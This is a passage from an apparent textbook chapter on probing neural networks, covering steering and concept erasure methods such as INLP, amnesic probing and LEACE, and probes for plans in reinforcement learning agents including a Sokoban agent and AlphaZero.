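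If removing the direction changes the output, the later layers depend on some information in that direction. That information may not be the property, because the direction can carry other information too, and almost any large change to the activations does some harm. Researchers therefore also remove random directions and compare the damage. If removing the direction leaves the output unchanged, the network doesn't need that direction, but it may still get the property from other directions or from another word's vector.

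Steering gives better evidence when the output changes in the way expected from changing the property. If a researcher steers a singular subject towards the plural, the network should assign a higher probability to "walk" than to "walks" and keep its other predictions. Random damage would hardly ever have this effect. If nothing changes, the later layers may not use that direction, the step may have been too small, or the layers may rely on a second copy of the property that still has its old value.

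### Correcting a verb's number

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used steering to correct a language model's grammar. The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a hidden state and a memory cell from each word to the next. It sometimes chose the wrong number (singular or plural) for a verb when other words separated the verb from its subject. In the sentences it got wrong, probes for number were already less accurate at the subject, so the researchers intervened there.

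The researchers trained four probes to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell in each of the two layers. After the model had read the subject, they paused it, compared each probe's prediction with the correct answer, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual. The probes also became more accurate on later words, so the change persisted.

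In one sentence, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model slightly preferred "suggest" before the intervention, with a log-probability of −5.70 against −5.75 for "suggests". After the intervention, "suggest" fell to −6.44 and "suggests" rose to −5.69. The values for the words in between changed by less than 0.03.

Across the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. These gains amount to 3 and 18 sentences, because the test had only 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, though Giulianelli and colleagues call the increase large. They supplied the correct grammatical number (singular or plural), so the gain doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. It does suggest that the model uses what the probes found, since a small random push would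 have been unlikely to favour the correct verb.

### What one removal leaves behind

Removing a probe's direction defeats that probe, but a new probe may still decode the property. Suppose two equally common classes have their means at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with independent Gaussian noise that has a variance of 1 in the first activation and 4 in the second. The best linear probe trusts the noisier activation less and has weights proportional to (1, 0.25). For the class at (1, 1), its score has

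mean = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25

variance = 1 + 0.25² × 4 = 1.25

The mean is 1.25/√1.25 ≈ 1.12 standard deviations above zero, so the score has the right sign about 87 per cent of the time. By symmetry, the same is true of the other class.

After removal, the activations vary only along the perpendicular direction, (−0.25, 1). A new probe can use the score −0.25h₁ + h₂, which has

mean = −0.25 + 1 = 0.75

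variance = 0.25² × 1 + 4 ≈ 4.06

This mean is 0.37 standard deviations above zero, so the new probe is right about 65 per cent of the time. The probe's direction isn't parallel to the line between the two class means, so removing it brings the means closer together but doesn't make them equal.

Jiang gives a starker example, in which a network writes a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing what the probe finds leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still decode y perfectly. The network fails if its later layers read the first copy and is unaffected if they read the second, even though the same amount of information about y remains in both cases.

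Jiang found this problem in networks trained on the Parity, S₃ and Dyck tasks discussed under control tasks. The study used four trained copies of each of five network designs per task, or 60 networks in total. After one direction was removed, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them. Removing the direction still reduced a network's accuracy by up to nearly a third on Dyck, but by at most 4.9 per cent on Parity and S₃.

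Jiang correctly concludes that neither a large drop in performance nor a small one shows whether a network needs the property. But a large drop is evidence that the network was using the copy that was removed, if removing random directions does little harm.

### Removing a property repeatedly

Kumar and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020. Each round trains a new linear probe and removes all of its directions from the network's representations. The rounds end when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

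When Jiang repeated the removal, taking out up to 100 directions in layers with 128 activations, the small effects on Parity and S₃ became large. Jiang measured the drop in accuracy as a share of the distance between normal accuracy and chance, so a drop of 1 means accuracy fell to chance. In nine of the ten combinations of task and design, the average drop was between 0.78 and 0.98. Removing the same number of random directions caused drops of at most 0.039.

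The exception was Mamba, a recurrent design, on the Parity task, where the average drop was 0.46. After 23 removals in one of its four copies, a new probe was 51.4 per cent accurate, barely above chance, but that copy still solved the task.

On Dyck, removing 100 random directions was destructive, so Jiang compared the effects of removing 32. The transformer lost 0.83 when the probes' directions were removed and 0.04 when random ones were, but the comparison was less clear for two older recurrent designs. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models on Parity and removed 256 directions from each. Pythia-160M lost 0.71 with the probes' directions removed and 0.024 with random ones removed, while Mamba-130M lost 0.89 and 0.013. New probes usually still performed above chance after the probes' directions were removed.

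These results show clearly that removing one direction can hide a large effect. The Parity and S₃ results are less surprising than they look as evidence that the network uses what the probes found, because the probes targeted the label the network had to output, and most of the removals took place in its last layer, where little computation remains. The random directions were also a lenient comparison, because the directions that probes find usually carry much more of the activations' variance than random ones do.

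### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed each property from the last layer's vectors and passed the results to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they instead removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its normal accuracy was about 94 per cent. Named-entity labels mark names of people, places and so on.

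| Property | Directions removed | Majority label | Probe before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.44 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.22 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 31.76 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named-entity label | 133 | 86.09 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
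| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.25 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.51 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy by 87 points, but random removal lowered it by 82, so most of that drop is weak evidence that BERT uses the labels. For fine parts of speech, the two kinds of removal differed by 44 points. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that probes decoded easily but the network didn't need, since BERT predicted words slightly better without them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used this information in earlier layers.

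They also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with the effect of removal. (The paper prints a Spearman correlation of 8.5, presumably meaning 0.085.) This result is fragile because it rests on only six properties, and it depends on using raw accuracy. When the majority baseline is subtracted from each probe's accuracy, the figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.77 with the drop in word prediction. The drop also grows steadily with the number of directions removed. The phrase boundary result is therefore better evidence than the reported lack of correlation that a probe's score doesn't show whether the network uses a property.

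The words that BERT predicted are more informative than its overall accuracy. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid each word, so that BERT had to guess it from the context. Removing information about broad parts of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 per cent and on conjunctions from 78 to 4, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal. One would expect these errors if BERT had been using parts of speech.

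### Removing less

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with visible words and got a different result from the random control. They also tried two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, from the mean of the other labels' vectors to the mean of that label's own. In the example with classes at ±(1, 1), this direction is (1, 1), and removing it once makes the class means equal. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in per cent, which was 94.12 before any removal.

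| Method | Dependency label removed | Random control | Fine part of speech removed | Random control | Broad part of speech removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 | 4.67 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 93.98 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 93.71 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions INLP found for the property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link there. But the random control may have removed too much, because INLP's directions overlap. In their version with hidden words, removing 738 INLP directions eliminated only 425 independent dimensions, whereas removing 738 random directions would normally eliminate 738.

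The gentler methods avoid this problem because they remove only 12 to 45 directions, and removing that many at random has almost no effect. Their results confirm that BERT uses all three properties, but much less than INLP suggested. Removing fine-grained parts of speech causes a drop of 23 to 29 points instead of about 80. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs but say that repeated runs gave similar results.

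### Erasing all linear information

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) gave LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, a mathematical guarantee by proving that a linear probe can learn nothing about a property if and only if every class has the same mean representation. The "if" direction follows from convexity. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss at the class mean. If all the means are equal, the probe can't do better than give every input the same probabilities.

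Many transformations make the means equal, and LEACE is the linear one (with a constant shift) that changes the representations least, by mean squared distance. For two labels it amounts to

h′ = h − d · w·(h − m)/(w·d)

where m is the mean of all the representations, d is the difference between the two class means, and w holds the weights of the best least-squares probe. The probe's weights determine how much to subtract, and the difference between the means determines the direction. In the example, m is zero, d is proportional to (1, 1) and w to (1, 0.25), so

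h′ = h − (0.8h₁ + 0.2h₂)(1, 1)

Both class means move to (0, 0). The average squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for mean projection.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left the tags decodable. INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6. LEACE damaged it only slightly until layer 8 and most at layer 11, although linear probes for parts of speech do best on earlier layers.

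LEACE does so little damage that researchers could also use it to erase parts of speech from every layer of a model in turn. This raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher using that method would have greatly overestimated the model's dependence on parts of speech.

Even LEACE may have overestimated how much some models rely on the information it erases. The loss of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is higher than the 2.66 bits of a predictor that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each token. Losing information can't by itself make a model worse than that predictor, so the later layers must also have processed the altered activations badly.

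LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. In the four-word example, the nouns and the verbs have the same mean, so LEACE would change nothing and an MLP probe would still separate them perfectly. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may recover information that a linear probe can't. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

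Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers convex losses but not every kind of score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the class means are equal. For example, if one class has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies two thirds of the values correctly.

### Damage to other properties

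A probe's direction may also mix in a correlated property, and then removal damages that property. In the previous section's example with four training points, the maximum-margin probe for c had the weights (1, 1), although c alone separated the classes. Removing this direction turns (c, s) into

((c − s)/2, (s − c)/2)

Suppose the later layers read only the second activation and output its sign. Before the removal, the output at (3, 1) was positive because s was 1. After the removal, the second activation is −1, so the output is negative. The output now depends on c, which the later layers did not use before, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses c. Kumar and colleagues proved that the first step of INLP can mix properties in this way and that later steps can't undo it. They criticise amnesic probing for this reason.

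*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful interventions may change the target more completely but also cause more unintended damage, which makes it harder to attribute a changed output to the target.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both faults in BERT, using sentences with a hidden verb, such as "the boy with the keys [hidden] the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". They trained a separate validation probe for each property on data where the two were uncorrelated, then compared the probes' predictions before and after each intervention.

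Completeness measures how closely the validation probe's prediction for the target matches the intended result. For steering, this is full confidence in the new number. For removal, it is equal probabilities for singular and plural. A second score measures how well the predictions for the other property stay the same. Canby and colleagues call it selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, and the table calls it preservation. Reliability combines the two:

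reliability = 2 × completeness × preservation/(completeness + preservation)

These are the scores on BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear steering | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Steering by an MLP probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Steering by an MLP probe's gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
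| PGD | Steering by an MLP probe's gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary. Without intervention, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.62 per cent of the time, but under most of AlterRep's settings it almost always chose the wrong one. Linear steering was the most reliable method in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, but gradient steering did better in the first nine, so an intervention that works in one layer may be a poor choice in another. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same kind of scores to steering methods on newer models, including Llama-3-8B.

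Canby and colleagues conclude that steering is much more reliable than removal, but part of the difference comes from how they measured completeness. They trained the validation probes on ordinary activations and didn't retrain them after the intervention. In the noun and verb example, the old probe gives every word a verb probability of 0.62 after removal, although its direction no longer carries any information. A confident prediction from an old probe therefore doesn't show that the property remains. Retraining the probe on the altered activations, as Jiang did, is a better test of whether removal was complete.

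### Activations the network never produces

Canby and colleagues suggest a deeper reason why removal scores low. Every English noun in their sentences is singular or plural, so no input would give BERT a subject without number. Neither the validation probes nor BERT's later layers were trained on vectors with number removed, so their response to one may reveal little about how BERT normally works. A steered vector at least corresponds to a natural input, the same sentence with "boys" in place of "boy".

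Steering can still produce activations that no real input would. If a network stores a label twice, as (y, y), and a researcher reverses only the first copy, (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1). The two copies now have opposite signs, which never happens on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that an intervention can change the output by activating a normally idle part of the network, which makes it look as if the network had been using the property. Suppose a probe decodes a property from two activations. Later layers ignore the first and respond only to the second, which is zero on every ordinary input. Training never adjusts the probe's weight on an activation that is always zero, so without weight decay that weight keeps its initial value. If that value isn't zero, steering along the probe's direction changes the second activation and therefore the output, although the network never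 used the property.

Researchers can check for this by comparing the steered vector with the one the network produces for a sentence that really has the other value. They can also copy that vector into the run, as Huang and Chang did with their shape-counting network, but this also transfers every other difference between the two inputs.

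## Setting up probes on a trained reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a network, called the agent, to choose actions. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the contents of every square on a game board, and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The agent's policy maps what it observes to a probability for each possible action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Many agents also output a value estimate, which predicts the reward still to come in the episode (one complete run, such as a single game).

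Researchers train a probe on an agent's activations the same way they train one on a language model's. But they can choose a language model's test sentences in advance, while an agent's own actions determine what it observes next. This complicates the choice of labels, test data and baselines.

### From recorded play to a reading

The researcher freezes the trained network and runs it for many episodes. At every step, a program saves the observation, the action, the reward and the activations of each layer. If the environment is a simulator, the program can also save facts that the agent never observed. The researcher then labels each step and trains a probe to predict the label from the activations.

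In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Each layer of the agent has 32 activations for every square. One probe uses a square's activations in one layer to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, or "never" if it won't. With five possible labels, the probe has only 160 weights (5 × 32). They trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 others.

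Researchers can run a trained probe at each step of a new episode, up to the point where the agent makes a decision. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor to a fork, and probes predict whether it will turn left or right. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for a case where left and right turns are equally common.

| Steps before the fork | Probe on the activations | Probe on the observation |
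|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 51 |
| 6 | 88 | 58 |
| 1 | 99 | 97 |

The turn becomes decodable from the activations between ten and six steps before the fork. One step before the fork, the agent is already walking close to the left or right wall, so a probe can predict the turn from the agent's position, and its 99 per cent accuracy at that step means little. In a single episode, the researcher can look for the step where the probe's probability of "left" rises and check what the agent had just observed. The rise shows when the turn became predictable, which may be before or after the network's choice became fixed.

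### What to use as the label

The label determines which question about a decision the probe can help answer. The examples below are for an agent in a maze with a locked door.

| Label | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Whether the agent has the key | Was this information available when the agent acted? |
| Expected outcome | The reward it collects from now on | Do the activations predict that the episode will go well? |
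| Later action | Whether it will go to the door or look elsewhere | Was the choice predictable before the agent made it? |

State labels can help explain why an agent fails. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained small recurrent networks to steer a hidden state. In one task, each step adds a 0 or a 1 to a sequence. The agent picks the symbol about half the time, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent earns a reward only if the final number of ones is even. It sees every symbol but has to keep track of the state (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even) by itself. Networks of the same design could track the state perfectly when Allchin trained them directly to predict it.

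On a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, an agent earned 41 per cent of the best achievable reward, although a linear probe predicted the state with accuracy 62 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common label. On a task based on the check digits of product barcodes, the agent earned 18 per cent of the best achievable reward, and the probe beat the same baseline by 3 points. The barcode agent probably didn't track the state, while the first agent had the information and still acted poorly. These are small artificial tasks in a single-author preprint, but they show how a state probe can help explain a low reward.

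A probe may decode a state that has no effect on the agent's action. On a similar task, Allchin edited the activations of five agents along the probe's direction. In three of them, the edits changed the action as predicted more often than random edits of the same size did, in up to 47 per cent of cases. In the other two, the edits worked no better than random ones.

Outcome labels can record the reward the agent went on to collect, or whether it won. They are specific to one policy, because a stronger player might win from a position where this agent loses. If the agent already outputs a value estimate, a probe mainly shows in which layer the information becomes available. If it doesn't, a probe can supply an estimate. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) fits linear probes to models that control robots, to monitor their progress during a task. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026)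 studies the same kind of model and distinguishes whether progress can be decoded from whether editing its encoding changes the robot's actions.

An outcome probe doesn't explain why the agent preferred one action to another, since its labels cover only the outcomes of actions the agent took. In a simulator, the researcher could return to the same step, force a different action and record the outcome.

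Labels for later actions are available only after the agent has acted. Bush and colleagues had to wait until the end of an episode to know that the agent would "never" push a box off a square again. Labels can also describe future events in the environment. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed driving networks for the car's own position one to four seconds later, and separately for the positions of surrounding vehicles. The car's own position reflects what the network will do, and probing for the other positions tests whether the network has information about what other drivers will do.

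A goal label, such as which object the agent is heading for, summarises many later actions. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that linear probes could decode subgoals from deep layers of a transformer trained on goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, although the training data did not label the subgoals. But the transformer was trained to predict recorded behaviour, so the decoded subgoals were those of the recorded agents and not necessarily its own.

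The same activations can predict one kind of label better than another, so *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) trains two probes on each representation of a short video. One predicts 24 numbers that describe the position and motion of a simulated body, and the other predicts the action taken in the last frame.

### Splitting the data by episode

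Neighbouring steps of an episode are nearly identical. If a researcher assigns 20 per cent of steps to the test set at random, about 96 per cent of the test steps will have a training step immediately before or after them. Suppose the label is which of two doors the agent finally opens, so it stays the same throughout an episode. A probe that can identify the maze from its walls can reproduce the label it learned from neighbouring steps. It would score almost 100 per cent even if a coin toss had decided the door in each episode.

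All steps of an episode should go on the same side of the train-test split, as Allchin did. Episodes that start from the same maze should also stay together. Bush and colleagues took their training and test episodes from separate sets of levels, and *From Memories to Maps* (2025) splits its data by task.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) chose their probes' settings using a validation set of 20 per cent of the timesteps. If those timesteps came from the same episodes as the training data, choosing settings this way would favour probes that memorise levels.

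Steps from the same episode remain dependent even when the data is split by episode. Two hundred episodes of 100 steps provide 20,000 examples but only 200 choices of door, so the researcher should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes.

### States the agent rarely visits

A good agent rarely reaches hopeless positions, so its own play contains few examples of them. Its behaviour can also make different properties occur together. If an agent always fetches the key before it approaches the door, "has the key" and "is near the door" may be almost the same label, and the probe can learn either one. Forcing some random actions at the start of an episode would produce cases where the two differ.

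An agent can also make a probe's task too easy by staying in a few states. Allchin tested for this by probing the same frozen networks on random play. In 153 randomly generated tasks, the measure was

recovery = (accuracy − majority accuracy)/(1 − majority accuracy)

On the agents' own play, average recovery was below 0.5 in 106 tasks. On random play, it was below 0.5 in 112, including ten where it had been at least 0.5 on the agents' own play. But random play includes situations that the trained agent would hardly ever face, so a probe's failure there may have little to do with the agent's usual decisions. Both results are therefore worth reporting.

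### Predicting actions without the network

The observation alone often reveals what an agent will do. For example, an agent's next ten moves are predictable if it is in a corridor with no exits. The most important baseline is therefore a probe of the same form that takes the observation as input instead of the activations. Bush and colleagues trained such baselines, and Jeon and colleagues report how much each probe outperforms such a baseline.

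For an agent without memory, the activations depend only on the current observation. If a probe on those activations beats a baseline that receives the same observation, the network has made the later action easier to extract but has not added information. A recurrent agent's activations also depend on earlier observations, so a fair baseline should receive those as well.

In Jeon and colleagues' driving networks, the activations predicted the positions of surrounding vehicles better than the raw input did, but the gains were mostly in simple driving, such as going straight. Before near-collisions, the networks often failed to predict the other vehicle's path in time. When Jeon and colleagues edited the activations to correct mistaken predictions, the car's own decoded path became safer. This is evidence that the predictions of the two vehicles' paths are connected inside the network, but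 it doesn't show that the car would drive more safely.

Layers near the output need a further baseline. In many agents, the last layer feeds a linear map and a softmax that give the action probabilities, and a linear probe has the same form. A probe for the next action could copy those weights and reproduce the policy's output, so a high score would be trivial. Using later actions as labels only partly avoids this problem. If an agent repeats its previous action 80 per cent of the time, a probe that decodes only the next action can predict the one after it with 80 per cent accuracy. The researcher can give the baseline the observation and the policy's output, then measure how much adding the activations improves the prediction, as in conditional probing.

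Accuracy can also be misleading when one label dominates. If the agent will never push a box off 90 per cent of the squares, always answering "never" is 90 per cent accurate. Bush and colleagues used macro F1 instead. F1 for a label combines the share of its predictions that are correct (precision) with the share of its real cases that the probe finds (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

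Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. Always answering "never" gets an F1 of 0.95 on that label and zero on each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is only 0.19.

### A random-label control for a grid world

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, which an observation baseline does not. In a grid world, small patterns of squares can replace words as the recurring unit. The design below adapts their definition and does not describe a published experiment.

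A pattern can consist of a square and its four neighbours. If each square can contain a wall, floor, a box, a target or the agent, there are at most 5⁵ = 3,125 patterns, and many of them will recur in new levels. A 3 × 3 block would allow almost two million, so too many of the patterns in the test would be new to the probe. A single square would allow only five, too few to test the probe's ability to memorise.

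Each pattern gets one of the labels "up", "down", "left", "right" and "never", drawn at random using the frequencies of the real labels. Every square with that pattern gets the same label, in both the training and the test episodes. A probe of the same design is then trained on these labels, and the selectivity is computed.

Very common patterns can distort the result. If floor surrounded by floor makes up 30 per cent of all squares, a single draw sets the labels for 30 per cent of the data. The researcher can limit the number of squares per pattern in both tasks and repeat the experiment with new draws.

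If 90 per cent of the test squares have patterns that also appear in the training data, and the probe guesses the others correctly 20 per cent of the time, the control ceiling is 92 per cent. If a probe scores 85 per cent on the real labels and only 40 per cent on the random ones, memorised local patterns can't easily explain its success.

The control wouldn't detect shortcuts that don't depend on these patterns. For example, a probe could learn that boxes near the left edge usually move right. To test for this, the researcher can adapt the position controls of Mehrafarin and Konstas and either give each grid location one random label or shuffle the real labels among examples from the same location. To test for shortcuts based on the step number, the researcher can swap whole label sequences between episodes, as Jiang did between inputs.

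Like other control tasks, it would also fail to detect when a probe relies on a correlated property. A box to the left of its target will often move right, so a probe could predict the push from the target's direction even if the network encodes no planned push. Li and colleagues' objection about words applies here too, since a later layer might have higher selectivity merely because local patterns are harder to read there.

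*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses fully shuffled labels as a control when it probes for the state of a simulator. These labels don't test memorisation, so they can't replace a control that does.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes in the current position and the seven before it, and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) left out the search and probed the network for concepts that human players use. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

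They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation has separate scores for matters such as the safety of the king. They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, layer and saved stage of training, they fitted a separate linear probe. The network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, so they added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. For concepts with continuous values, training minimised

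average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

where z is the vector of activations, c is the value of the concept and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They scored these probes by R². For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the two answers and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The positions came from 100,000 human games. McGrath and colleagues used the same positions at every stage of AlphaZero's training, so changes in its style of play couldn't affect the comparison between stages. They removed duplicates and sampled 100,000 positions for training the probes and 30,000 for testing them, but they split the data by position rather than by game, so positions from the same game could end up in both sets. This leakage is probably small for most concepts. The training set contains only about one position per game, so if a game has about 80 positions,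 few test positions have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The leakage could be worse for rare yes-or-no concepts, where the balanced sample may use many positions from the same games.

McGrath and colleagues used two controls. One was a probe on the network's input, a baseline for measuring what the layers add. The other replaced the concept's value at each position with a random number. Since no position occurs twice, this control doesn't test memorisation.

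Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score for a position. Their accuracy began to rise after 16,000 training steps, and from 64,000 steps on, R² exceeded 0.75 beyond the tenth layer. Many other concepts became easier to decode at around 32,000 steps, about when the network's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly. A second training run gave similar results.

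Probes on deeper layers were better at detecting whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were the opponent's turn. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead. The scores support the claim that the network computes something closely related to the threat, but they don't show that it uses this to choose its moves. For some other concepts, including Stockfish's overall score for threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. The later layers may have discarded that information or encoded it nonlinearly, and a researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed it.

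McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 positions where the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because the program's search plays out exchanges of pieces before using it. AlphaZero's network has to evaluate positions in the middle of an exchange, so the probe probably picked up a real difference between the programs.

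McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value estimate from the concepts, without using the activations. The difference in material (the pieces each side has) was a useful predictor from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility were useful from about 32,000. When they used only the numbers of pieces, the weights approached the piece values given in chess books. This relates the concepts to an output, but only by correlation, because the network could be responding to other features of the board that vary with the concepts.

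They acknowledge several limits. A probe penalized to keep few weights can miss a concept that the network encodes separately for each square, such as a threat to the queen. No R² threshold establishes that a network represents a concept, and a probe may have found only a correlate. Testing whether the network uses a concept is also difficult, because changing the board usually changes other concepts too, and changing the activations may produce values that never occur in play.

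The method also depends on concepts people have already defined. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead searched AlphaZero's representations for new concepts without human labels. It kept those that another AI agent could learn and that differed from those in human games, then tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn to apply them.

Nearly all of McGrath and colleagues' labels describe the present position. One group records whether the next move is a capture on a given square, but those moves come from the human games. A probe trained on these labels predicts what a human player did, and AlphaZero might have chosen differently. To probe for AlphaZero's own decisions, a researcher would have to let it play on from each position and label the moves it made.

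## Probing game-playing agents for plans

Some game-playing programs, such as AlphaZero, plan because their designers built in a search procedure. A model-free agent has only a network that chooses its actions, with no search procedure and no separate model that predicts what the environment will do next. Its play alone can't show whether it has learned to plan, because a large enough set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same moves. Researchers have therefore probed these networks for moves the agents have not made yet.

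### Sokoban and the agent

In Sokoban, walking into a box pushes it one square further in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level becomes unsolvable. One careless push at the start can cause this in a level that takes dozens of moves to finish.

Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Each of its three layers updates a square's activations using the activations of that square and its eight neighbours, along with a summary of the whole board. All three layers run three times before every action, and each run is called a tick. The probes read the cell state, the memory that each layer carries from one tick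 to the next. The agent trained on 900,000 levels for 250 million steps and then solved 97.3 per cent of new ones.

Guez and colleagues already suspected that DRC agents plan, because the agents solve more levels when they have to stand still for the first few steps. These "thinking steps" give the network extra ticks while the board stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a copy of the agent, and six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 per cent.

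Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for evidence of each part separately.

### A direction for every square

Bush and colleagues expected the network to represent its plan as a map rather than a list of actions such as "left, left, up", because its activations are laid out like the board. They gave each square two labels. One is the direction of the next box push from that square, as in the previous section. The other, the agent approach direction, is the direction in which the agent will next enter the square. Either label can also be "never". If a box is two squares to the left of its target and the agent is about to push it there, the box's square and the square between it and the target both have the box label "right".

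The training data had about 106,600 steps and the test data about 25,700, with 64 labelled squares in each step. Besides the small probe that reads a single square, Bush and colleagues trained a 1,440-weight probe that reads the 3 × 3 block around the square. The baselines read the same squares of the observation, which uses seven numbers to describe what each square contains. The table gives macro F1, averaged here from the scores Bush and colleagues report for each label.

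| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3 × 3 block | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3 × 3 block | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The contents of a single square reveal almost nothing about future routes, and the one-square baselines never predicted up, down or left. The activations at the same square predict these directions well, so the network must have brought in information from elsewhere on the board. Reading a larger block helped the baselines much more than the probes, which suggests that the network stores most of a square's label at that square. But the baselines are weak, and a more powerful classifier that saw the whole board might also predict much of the route. The gap between the probes and the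 baselines therefore doesn't measure how much of the computation is unique to this network.

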